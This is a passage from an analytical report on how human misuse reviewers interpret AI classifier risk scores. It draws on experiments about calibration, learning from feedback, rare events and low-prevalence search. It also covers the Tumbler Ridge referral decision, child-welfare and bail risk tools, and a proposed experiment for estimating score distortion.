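*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger benefit. In the experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering alone, they saw an answer presented as an AI's, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" advice and by 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" advice.

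Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in a different sense from Nizri and colleagues, so their results may not conflict as directly as they seem to. Fregosi and colleagues wrote the AI's answers in advance, and half of them were wrong. They called the advice calibrated if a right answer had a high-confidence label or a wrong answer had a low-confidence one. Eight puzzles had calibrated advice, seven had the labels reversed, and five had medium-confidence labels.

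An AI whose "high" confidence means 80% is perfectly calibrated, in the usual sense, if one in five of its high-confidence answers is wrong. Under the puzzle experiment's definition, that wrong answer would count as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compares confidence labels that happened to match whether the answer was correct with labels that didn't. Any realistic classifier will produce some of both, however well calibrated it is.

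So the two experiments don't conflict. In the puzzle experiment, some labels separated right answers from wrong ones and others didn't, and people benefited greatly from those that did. Isotonic regression keeps the predictions in order, so the raw and calibrated rain forecasts separated wet days from dry ones almost equally well, and there was no comparable benefit to find. The outcomes also differed, since the puzzles had checkable answers and the rain participants only reported how they felt about cancelling.

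Part of the 18-point gap may also come from the puzzles. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so the "calibrated" puzzles may have been easier or come with more correct AI answers. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and reused items as a limitation.

The experiment is still good evidence that a confidence label can change what people do. Participants who started with a wrong answer usually switched when the right advice had a high label, but usually kept their answer when the label was misleadingly low. Wrong advice was also much more persuasive with a high label than with a low one. A reviewer who sees "low" next to a real case of misuse may be similarly slow to act on it, though a low label will be correct much more often in a queue than it was in the experiment.

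Even perfectly calibrated scores can be more useful to some people than to others. In the card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), three groups used the same calibrated AI, but its probabilities fitted two groups' hunches better than the third's. When their first guess was wrong, players in those two groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the third. Adjusting the AI's probabilities to suit the third group's hunches closed only about two points of that gap.

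### Could people have corrected the scores themselves?

The rain and loan participants saw the real outcome after every scenario, so they had 20 chances to notice and adjust if the raw scores were misleading. This might be another reason calibration changed so little.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, show that people can learn from feedback what an AI's stated confidence means. They had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was most common in a short animation. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Some participants had an AI with roughly symmetrical confidence, and others had an overconfident one, for which the best policy was to believe it only when its confidence was above 75%.

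In the first ten rounds, people with the overconfident AI judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 62% for those with the ordinary AI. By the last ten of 50 rounds, the figures were 87% and 86%, so the overconfidence no longer made their judgments less accurate. The rain and loan participants had less than half as many rounds, and their task gave them less reason to learn, but some of them may have made part of the same adjustment. The photograph experiment also fits this explanation, since miscalibration was harmful there when people got no feedback.

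Li and Steyvers also estimated how people read the AI's confidence before they had any feedback. They used the log-odds line from research on probability weighting. The average starting slope was 0.69, so people responded to differences in confidence less than they should if the numbers were accurate. Participants also generally tended to believe the AI at the start. Together, these estimates mean that an average participant would treat a stated 5% as about 19%, a stated 50% as about 65%, and a stated 95% as about 93%.

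That is one of the closest parallels to the 1992 curve in research on AI scores, and the slope has the same value as Tversky and Kahneman's γ for losses. The match is probably a coincidence. The starting slope was very uncertain and varied widely between people, and it comes from a model fitted to judgements of whether the AI was right, not to choices in which one mistake was worse than the other. Still, the result suggests that people new to a classifier may read too much into its low scores, for reasons that have as much to do with trust as with risk.

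People may also need something other than the calibrated number to improve their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. During practice, they saw predictions from a model that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the model's verdicts.

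When the participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the overcautious probabilities had become substantially better calibrated. When this group said 95%, the true rate was about 70% at the start and about 83% by the end. They hadn't become noticeably better than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they had mostly learned to express less certainty.

The experiment measured stated probabilities, not actions, so it can't show how people weight a score when deciding what to do. But the result may matter for reviewers who are overconfident in their own reading of a conversation. The inverse-weighting correction makes most displayed numbers more extreme, whereas less extreme numbers helped in the cell experiment.

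### When the score accuses someone

Unlike a forecast of rain, a high misuse score amounts to an accusation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to an AI that accuses others of lying. The 373 participants read accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, some of them partly invented, and saw a fictitious AI's verdict on each. One version of the AI was right 89% of the time and the other 54%.

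People followed the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one. But they deviated more from its verdicts the more confident it was, especially when the verdict was that the writer was lying, and their involvement either lowered the AI's performance or left it unchanged. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because people overestimate their own ability to detect lies, assume by default that others are honest, and dislike the social consequences of accusing someone.

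The experimenters assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Participants who noticed this would have been justified in ignoring the confidence level, but not in resisting high-confidence verdicts more. Some of the pattern may also be arithmetic, because answers near the middle of a scale are always further from extreme predictions than from moderate ones. Someone who underweights high probabilities would also answer this way. Neither explanation accounts for the extra resistance to accusations.

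Misuse reviewers accuse people as part of their job, so they may be less reluctant to do so than these volunteers. Any remaining reluctance would probably lower the weight they give to every misuse score. A correction based on lottery choices would then raise high scores by too little, and it would display a 5% flag as 1.6% to a reviewer already inclined to let the user off.

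## Does repeated experience with flags weaken or reverse the distortion?

On the first day, a reviewer who sees a flag scored 0.02 has only the score to go on. After a year, the same reviewer may remember hundreds of such flags, nearly all of them innocent. People who read that a bad outcome has a small probability tend to act as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn the probability from experience often act as if it were less likely than it is. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

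### Reading the odds and living with them

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could press them as often as they liked to find out what each one paid. They then chose one button for a single draw that counted.

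One of the six problems resembles a reviewer's choice between spending time on an investigation and risking a miss. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds but only 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Across all six problems, the share of students who picked the option with the better average differed by 36 percentage points between the two groups, always in the direction that would be expected if those who pressed the buttons gave rare events too little weight. Each comparison had only 25 students per group.

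The gap is smaller in the research as a whole. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when they counted how often people chose the option that looks better if the rare event gets little weight, and 13.4 when they counted how often choices departed from the predictions of the 1992 version of prospect theory.

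Those averages combine two types of choice. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and far smaller when both were risky. Choosing between escalating a flag, which has a known downside, and dismissing it, which risks a rare disaster, is close to the first type. Choosing between closing an account and dismissing the flag is closer to the second, because either can go wrong. If the pattern carries over to misuse review, experience should change decisions about escalation more than decisions about account closures.

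### Have people underweighted the rare event, or just not seen it?

The simplest cause of the gap is small samples. Hertwig and colleagues' students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total. In the problem with the 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The first 12 may have weighed what they saw correctly, but the loss was rarer in their samples than in the gamble itself.

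Flags scored 0.02 would mislead people in the same way. Even if the scores are calibrated and a reviewer learns the outcome of every flag, there is a 67% chance that the first 20 will include no misuse. The reviewer needs 35 flags for about an even chance of seeing at least one case, and 228 for a 99% chance. Only flags with known outcomes count toward these totals, so a reviewer who learns the truth about a random one in 20 needs about 700 flags for an even chance of seeing a confirmed case.

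*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) makes the same point about doctors. At a rate of two seizures per 10,000 vaccinations, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing one. A doctor who trusts personal experience over the published figure is therefore relying on a smaller sample. The same is true of a reviewer who trusts memory over a calibrated score, because the score is based on far more cases than one person can remember.

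Another possible cause is recency. People may rely mostly on the last few outcomes, which are unlikely to include a rare one. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people chose when to stop drawing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop once they have seen something that settles the matter, in which case the last draws will agree with the choice. Reviewers can't stop the queue when they reach a conclusion, so this sort of recency may matter less in misuse review than in the laboratory.

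That leaves real underweighting, in which people see a rare event as often as its probability implies but still give it too little weight. Wulff and colleagues looked for it in trials where the observed frequency was within a tenth of the true probability, such as 9% to 11% of draws for a 10% outcome. The gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data, so small samples can't be its only cause.

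But a gap between two groups doesn't show that either group underweights anything. If readers treat 10% as 17%, and people with experience treat it as 10%, the two groups will choose differently even though the second has no bias. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the original research on the gap concerned what people chose, and that the gap doesn't require a reversed weighting curve.

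Attempts to estimate the curve directly have produced conflicting results. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported that people with experience underweighted rare events and 14 reported overweighting. Another three found overweighting that was weaker than in choices from stated odds. In Wulff and colleagues' own exploratory estimates, choices between a certain and a risky option fitted a nearly straight line, which means almost no distortion. The most defensible reading is that good experience weakens the usual overweighting, and that small samples account for much of its reversal. A reviewer who learned every outcome might end up close to the right decision, but one who learned only a few could easily overcorrect and give rare events too little weight.

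Two findings suggest that reviewers would neglect rare misuse less than people in button-pressing experiments neglect rare losses. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people still acted as if rare outcomes were less common than they were, but less so when the rare outcome was also the most extreme one, as a missed attack would be. Participants in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* were surprisingly reluctant to take a gamble with a rare bad outcome, perhaps because they already knew that the outcome existed. Misuse reviewers also know that attacks can happen, whereas someone pressing an unlabelled button may not know that a loss of 32 is possible.

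### When there is a score as well as a memory

Reviewers can have both a stated probability and a record of outcomes. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when people have both, experience often takes precedence over the stated probability. They cite an analysis of 14 well-known oddities in choices from stated odds. Most of these disappeared or reversed after people made a few choices with feedback, even though they could still read the full odds. Hertwig and Wulff also report that a warning has more influence when it comes before people start making decisions than after a run of safe experiences. A new reviewer might therefore take a warning about rare disasters more seriously than a colleague who has dismissed thousands of harmless flags.

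However, the gambles in this research stay the same from one draw to the next, while a reviewer may see a score of 0.02 on one flag and 0.30 on another. A hundred innocent flags at 0.02 are very weak evidence about the next one at 0.30, so the reviewer has to learn what each score means to benefit from experience.

Li and Steyvers tested this kind of learning in their experiment with coloured dots, where people judged whether an AI was right. Besides the ordinary and overconfident AIs described earlier, the experiment included an underconfident one. People's accuracy with it rose from 62% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 88% in the last ten. People did about equally well with all three AIs.

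The fourth AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. People judged it correctly only 42% of the time at first, worse than guessing, and 69% by the end. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in this group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. According to Li and Steyvers' model, those who failed to learn mostly ended up ignoring the confidence, without realizing that high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

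A misuse classifier is unlikely to score harmless content higher than misuse overall, but it could do so for some kinds of content. For example, a model's refusals can trigger flags, and if long, careful refusals got the highest scores in some category, reviewers of that category might learn to disregard the score altogether.

Participants learned impressively well, but the task was much easier to learn from than a review queue. The AI was wrong half the time, so a participant saw about 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones. To see 25 cases of misuse at a score of 0.02, a reviewer would need 1,250 flags with known outcomes. Participants also found out the truth after every judgement, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

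Even with this help, people didn't fully learn to use the confidence. On the log-odds scale, the slope of their responses to the first three AIs rose from roughly 0.5 to almost 3, but the correct slope was 8, given how the experimenters generated the confidence figures. Some of the shortfall may be random error, because the model estimates beliefs from simple right-or-wrong judgements. Still, someone who used the confidence perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and people finished at 86% to 88%.

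### What happens after a confident mistake?

Reviewers may also start to ignore a classifier after its confident flags prove wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each given with at least 70% confidence. The AI then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions.

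The confident mistakes did lasting damage. People who saw them bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that did not, and 78% of their bets were correct, compared with 89%. After the mistakes, they earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five correct answers with very low confidence lowered earnings by a similar amount, to 4.2 cents, but reduced bets by less. A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets.

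In versions with seven or nine confident mistakes, people later got better at telling when the AI was right, but their bets barely increased. Their judgement seems to have recovered sooner than their willingness to bet. A manager who looked only at how often reviewers agree with a classifier would miss that difference.

However, the design makes the AI's mistakes unusually surprising. During normal operation, the AI was always right when its confidence was above 55%, so some loss of trust was reasonable after five wrong answers at 70% or more. With a calibrated misuse classifier, about one in ten flags at 0.9 will be innocent. A reviewer who treats each of those as a malfunction will lose trust in a classifier that is working correctly.

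Losing trust in the scores can make reviewers stricter as well as more lenient. If a dismissed flag scored 0.02 turns out to have been a real threat, the reviewer may stop trusting low scores and start escalating low-scoring flags. If a flag scored 0.9 turns out to have come from a novelist, the same loss of trust could lead the reviewer to dismiss high-scoring flags.

### Missing what you rarely see

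Rarity can affect whether a reviewer spots misuse, as well as how they act on a known chance of it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2005 with experiments on visual search, which means finding a target among distractors, as airport baggage screeners do. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

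Their meta-analysis combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but they were about as good at telling targets from distractors as when targets were common. The shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but the reported shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which may have inflated the average. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. The shift was considerably larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they could see from the feedback how rare the targets were.

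More misses don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Suppose a reviewer sees only how suspicious each conversation looks. Suspiciousness follows one bell curve for innocent conversations and another for misuse, with averages two standard deviations apart. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off misses about 2% of misuse when half of all conversations are misuse, and about 44% when only 2% are. It misses more when misuse is rare because catching more of it would mean acting against too many innocent people. We would need to compare the laboratory shift with the best cut-off for the costs involved before calling it an error.

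Searchers also give up sooner when they aren't finding targets, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, and this habit is less defensible. In a long conversation, the sentence that reveals a plan could be near the end. A reviewer who has learned to expect nothing may stop reading before reaching it, and changing the weight given to the score would not help.

Feedback can change the direction of the effect. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. With feedback after every image, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

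After a run of rare targets with feedback, people also remained reluctant to call cells abnormal in the next part of the experiment, even though half the cells were abnormal again and they no longer received feedback. A reviewer who moves from a queue of low scores to a queue of high ones might show the same reluctance.

In some tasks, people without feedback do the opposite and widen the category as its members become rare. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments published in 2018 by David Levari and colleagues, in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became less common, people called more of the in-between ones blue. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

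Of these tasks, judging research proposals is perhaps the most like judging policy violations. Harassment has no clear boundary, and a reviewer who hasn't seen a serious case for weeks may begin to treat rude messages as abuse. This would look like overweighting small probabilities, but the cause would be different. The reviewer would count more of the flags as misuse, whereas someone who only overweights the score would count them correctly and still act too often.

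Lyu and colleagues report that the widening is much less reliable than the ordinary rare-target effect. It appears most consistently when people have no feedback, no clear standard and no idea how common the targets are. A calibrated score removes the last condition. People who know that targets are rare can become reluctant to report them even without feedback, so when the standard is clear, missed misuse is a more likely problem than widening. *You shall not pass*, a paper on spotting fake IDs, reports that people were more likely to accept mismatched faces when these were rare, and did so with comparatively high confidence.

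Frequent false alarms could also lead to probability matching, which means responding to an alarm about as often as it is real. A reviewer who did this would escalate one in five of the flags scored 0.2. With a threshold of 10%, missing a case of misuse does nine units of harm for every unit done by escalating an innocent flag. If the reviewer chose at random which of 1,000 such flags to escalate, they would miss 160 of the 200 cases of misuse and escalate 160 innocent flags, doing 1,600 units of harm. Escalating all 1,000 would do 800. Neither overweighting nor underweighting predicts probability matching, because both imply that a reviewer treats identical flags alike.

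### Which kind of knowledge does a misuse reviewer have?

The effect of repeated experience depends on the type of misuse. A reviewer who opens an image flagged as child abuse material can usually see whether the classifier was right, so the feedback is nearly immediate and almost complete. When a flagged conversation hints at violence, the reviewer may never find out whether the classifier was right, because the user might have been joking, changed their mind, or gone to another service.

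The feedback reviewers do get is also lopsided. A wrongly banned user can appeal, and a specialist can report back on an escalated case, but reviewers seldom learn what happened after a dismissal. If a reviewer dismisses 1,000 flags scored 0.02, about 20 of them are misuse. If only one of those 20 comes to light, the reviewer sees a misuse rate of 0.1% instead of 2%. The reviewer could weigh every known outcome perfectly and still treat the flags as 20 times safer than they are.

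A single case may have an outsized effect. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves, including cold ones. They also cite a study of young drivers, who drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision and then began to drive less carefully again. After a missed attack, a review team might likewise escalate nearly everything for a while, then gradually return to dismissing low scores as it sees more harmless flags.

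For a flag scored 0.02, the two kinds of knowledge lead to opposite predictions. A reviewer who relies on the printed number and distorts it as in the 1992 experiment, with γ at 0.69, acts as if the chance were about 6%. A reviewer who relies on remembered outcomes, with the lopsided feedback above and no recent disaster, acts as if it were about 0.1%. Whether either of them makes a mistake depends on how bad a miss is, compared with escalating an innocent user's flag:

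| Cost of a miss | Correct threshold | Right decision at 2% | Reviewer who relies on the score | Reviewer who relies on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as bad | 10% | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 19 times as bad | 5% | Dismiss | Escalate | Dismiss |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | Escalate | Escalate | Dismiss |

The 6% is only a rough guide, because the 1992 formula is unreliable for probabilities this small. A reviewer who neglects such probabilities will look like the reviewer in the last column, even with no experience of flags.

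New reviewers probably start nearer the fourth column, and those who handle many low-scoring flags probably drift towards the fifth. The drift should be slower for violence than for spam, since reviewers know how terrible a missed attack would be. But it may not stop at the right place, because reviewers get feedback mainly on the flags they escalate. Specialists will tell a reviewer who escalates too many 2% flags that about 49 in 50 were innocent, and the reviewer can adjust. Reviewers who dismiss too many will hear almost nothing, and may take the silence as proof of good judgement.

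## Can the distortion be seen in real review decisions?

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing gun violence for several days. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

This is perhaps the best-known decision about a misuse flag. At first sight, it looks like the mistake that probability weighting predicts at the top of the scale, where people give a large risk too little weight.

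### What OpenAI decided in June 2025

About a dozen employees debated what to do about the account, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, though OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral.

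A company spokeswoman told the newspaper that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the account did not meet that standard. OpenAI also said that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Loss of privacy and distress are harms of a false positive, as this report uses the term.

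Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the standard slightly differently in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Planning is narrower than risk, since a person can be dangerous without having planned anything, so a score calibrated to one would be wrong for the other.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria to allow for a user who may be about to commit violence but has not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of the automated systems' thresholds, and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The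 policy OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires an "imminent and credible risk", with the same flexibility about what the user must reveal. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Other claims about the decision are so far only allegations. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that leadership did not act. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province relies partly on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and partly on whistleblowers, so its complaint is not fully independent of the newspaper's story. In another suit, the husband of a school employee who died in the attack alleges that OpenAI rejected a recommendation to refer the account twice, and that worries about the company's reputation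 and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies that those worries affected the decision and says that Altman was not involved. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) notes that the court has not ruled on liability.

On 3 December 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to make most of the chat logs public, apart from material about weapons and explosives (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were, but they won't show how OpenAI's staff weighed the risk.

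### Why one case can't reveal a weighting curve

OpenAI has not published a misuse score for the account or said whether its reviewers saw one, so we can't tell whether they gave a score too little weight.

A demanding standard would also have been enough to produce the decision. If everyone involved put the chance of serious violence at 20% and treated it as exactly 20%, and the company required at least 50% before calling the police, it would make no referral. If the evidence supported 93% and the company required 90%, a reviewer with the average distortion from the 1992 experiment would make no referral either, because that reviewer in effect needs 96%. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether the standard or the distortion had caused it.

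O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today slightly favours the first explanation, because looser criteria could reverse the decision without anyone weighing the risk differently. But she made the statement after the shooting, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

Prospect theory doesn't clearly predict the decision anyway. Very few people who write about shootings go on to commit one, so the correct probability in June 2025 may well have been low. The 1992 curve gives low probabilities too much weight, which should lead to too many referrals. The theory would then fit the employees who wanted to call the police better than it fits the leaders who refused. To explain the refusal, we would have to assume that the leaders thought violence was likely but gave that probability too little weight, that the risk was so small that they ignored it, or that long experience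 of harmless flags had reassured them. All three are possible, and nothing on the public record favours one over the others.

Knowing the outcome makes all of this harder to judge. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people told how an episode ended rate that ending as more likely than people who weren't told, and judge the relevance of the facts differently. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in a court filing that more than 10,000 of the messages mention neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs. Anyone who reads the logs now knows what to look for, and will see messages sent months after the reviewers made their decision.

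The case is also famous because of how it ended. Suppose 1,000 accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025, and the user of one later attacked somebody. If OpenAI had referred none of them to the police, we would hear about that one terrible mistake but not about the other 999 accounts. Whether the policy was wrong depends on whether 999 needless referrals would do more harm than one missed attack, and we can't tell that from the attack alone.

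More cases would help, and OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, did not break the total down by country or type of threat, and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Even if the number has risen since 2025, the cause could be the looser criteria, more users, more violent conversations or more nervous reviewers.

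OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He was released with an electronic bracelet after 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. A company may therefore be unable to judge whether its reviewer was right, even after an arrest. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include referral counts by country.

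### Child-welfare calls and bail hearings

Researchers know much more about risk scores in public agencies, where they can often compare the score, the decision and what happened next.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a program has scored these reports from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to cancel it.

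Workers seemed to overreact to low risks and underreact to high ones, as prospect theory predicts, even before the program gave them scores, so distorted scores can't explain the pattern. *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Dan Hurley, 2018) reports that when researchers scored old calls, they found that workers had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk families and had not investigated 27% of the highest-risk ones. The workers were relying on case histories and allegations, and anyone who reads those imperfectly will treat low-risk and high-risk families too much alike. Some investigations of low-risk families may also have been justified, since an allegation can deserve a visit even if the child is very unlikely to end up in care.

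De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers' decisions changed once they could see the score. A technical fault had produced the wrong score for some calls, so the researchers could compare the score shown with the correct one. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

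This is encouraging for the county, but it also means that override rates can look like evidence of probability weighting when there is none. Suppose that 100 families have the top score and 100 have the bottom score, and that a fault has put 15 families in each group by mistake. Workers who judged every case correctly would override the 15 wrong scores in each group and follow the other 85. An analyst who compared their decisions with only the displayed scores would find 15% of high scores ignored and 15% of low scores treated as dangerous, and might wrongly conclude that the workers had a flattened weighting curve.

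Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found another reason for overrides in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They analysed four years of the county's decisions and interviewed workers. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9 by looking at the whole case and adjusting for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. The Associated Press, reporting on the research in 2022, said workers disagreed with the algorithm about a third of the time. That overall rate can't be used to tell whether they disagreed at the ends of the scale, where probability weighting should matter most.

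A more basic problem with using Allegheny County as a test is that its scores are ranks, not probabilities. A score of 20 means that a family is in roughly the riskiest 5%, not that it has a 95% chance of some outcome. Prospect theory describes how people weight probabilities, so it can't be used to predict how much weight a worker will give to a rank.

Bail decisions show a similar pattern. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges would have released 90% of defendants without money bail at the first decision if they had followed the recommendations. They released 29%, so they must have overridden at least two thirds of the recommendations to release.

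That could be overreaction to small risks, or it could be a sensible response to a judge's own incentives. A released defendant who kills somebody can end the judge's career, while nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who weighs those consequences has a lower threshold for detention, which could explain the result without any distortion of probabilities.

At the high end of the scale, the best evidence comes from New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases and found that judges had released 48.5% of the defendants it put in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% failed to appear in court. This suggests that the judges weren't acting on reassuring information the algorithm lacked, because the defendants they released would then have been safer than predicted.

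*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) used New York data to look for errors about both low-risk and high-risk defendants. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk, and those judges responded too little to the differences between the two groups. This is the closest field evidence to a weighting curve with γ below 1. However, the judges never saw the predictions used to evaluate them, so the finding is about how they assess defendants rather than how they interpret probabilities.

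*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a court gave the judge a risk assessment in a random half of about 1,900 cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. When a score has little effect on decisions, distorting it can't do much harm, but ignoring a good score could be as harmful as acting on a distorted one.

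The pattern does appear in real decisions, at both ends of the scale and even among experienced professionals. But these studies don't establish that displaying a probability causes it. In the two strongest examples, from Allegheny County before 2016 and from New York, people saw no such number. I expect misuse reviewers to underreact to the differences between flags too, but on this evidence the cause could easily be how they read the conversations.

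### A test in a live queue

An AI company could test this by running an experiment in its own review queue. For each flag, it would need to record the displayed score, the reviewer's action, the consequences the reviewer had been told to consider, and whether the flag turned out to be misuse. It would also show the score on some flags and hide it on others at random. The flags with hidden scores couldn't sit in a queue sorted by score, because their position would hint at the score.

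Comparing the two groups would show whether the score improves decisions, but not whether reviewers distort it. Suppose reviewers should act on 2% of the flags scored 0.05, but they act on 40% when the score is hidden and 15% when they can see it. Seeing the score has improved their decisions a great deal, but they may still be giving the 5% too much weight.

The company also can't estimate γ directly from a graph of actions against scores. A reviewer who makes many random errors will produce a flat graph even if they don't distort the probabilities. Reviewers also have their own evidence from the conversation, some of which the classifier has already used.

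To separate these, the company could ask reviewers for their own estimate of the probability of misuse before it reveals the score. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the displayed score, $r$ the log-odds of the reviewer's first estimate, and $b$ the log-odds of the cost-based threshold. The company then fits two models to the flags with visible scores. One predicts what the reviewer does:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})}=k+c_x\,x+c_r\,r-c_b\,b$$

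The other predicts whether the flag really is misuse:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{misuse})}{1-\Pr(\text{misuse})}=a+\beta_x\,x+\beta_r\,r$$

The second model shows how much weight reviewers should give the score and their own estimate. If the classifier is overconfident, or if the reviewer has already noticed most of what it detected, $\beta_x$ will be below 1, and a reviewer who discounts the score by that much is not making a mistake.

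The coefficient $c_b$ measures how strongly reviewers respond to a change in the threshold. Random errors shrink $c_x$, $c_r$ and $c_b$ by the same factor, so dividing by $c_b$ removes their effect. The estimate of γ is therefore

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{c_x/c_b}{\beta_x}.$$

Suppose that $c_x$ is 1.24, $c_r$ is 1.0 and $c_b$ is 2.0, while $\beta_x$ is 0.9 and $\beta_r$ is 0.5. Reviewers then give the score a relative weight of 1.24/2.0 = 0.62 when it should be 0.9, so the estimate of γ is 0.62/0.9 ≈ 0.69. They give their own reading the correct relative weight, 1.0/2.0 = 0.5, so they distort only the printed score.

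Other habits would leave different traces:

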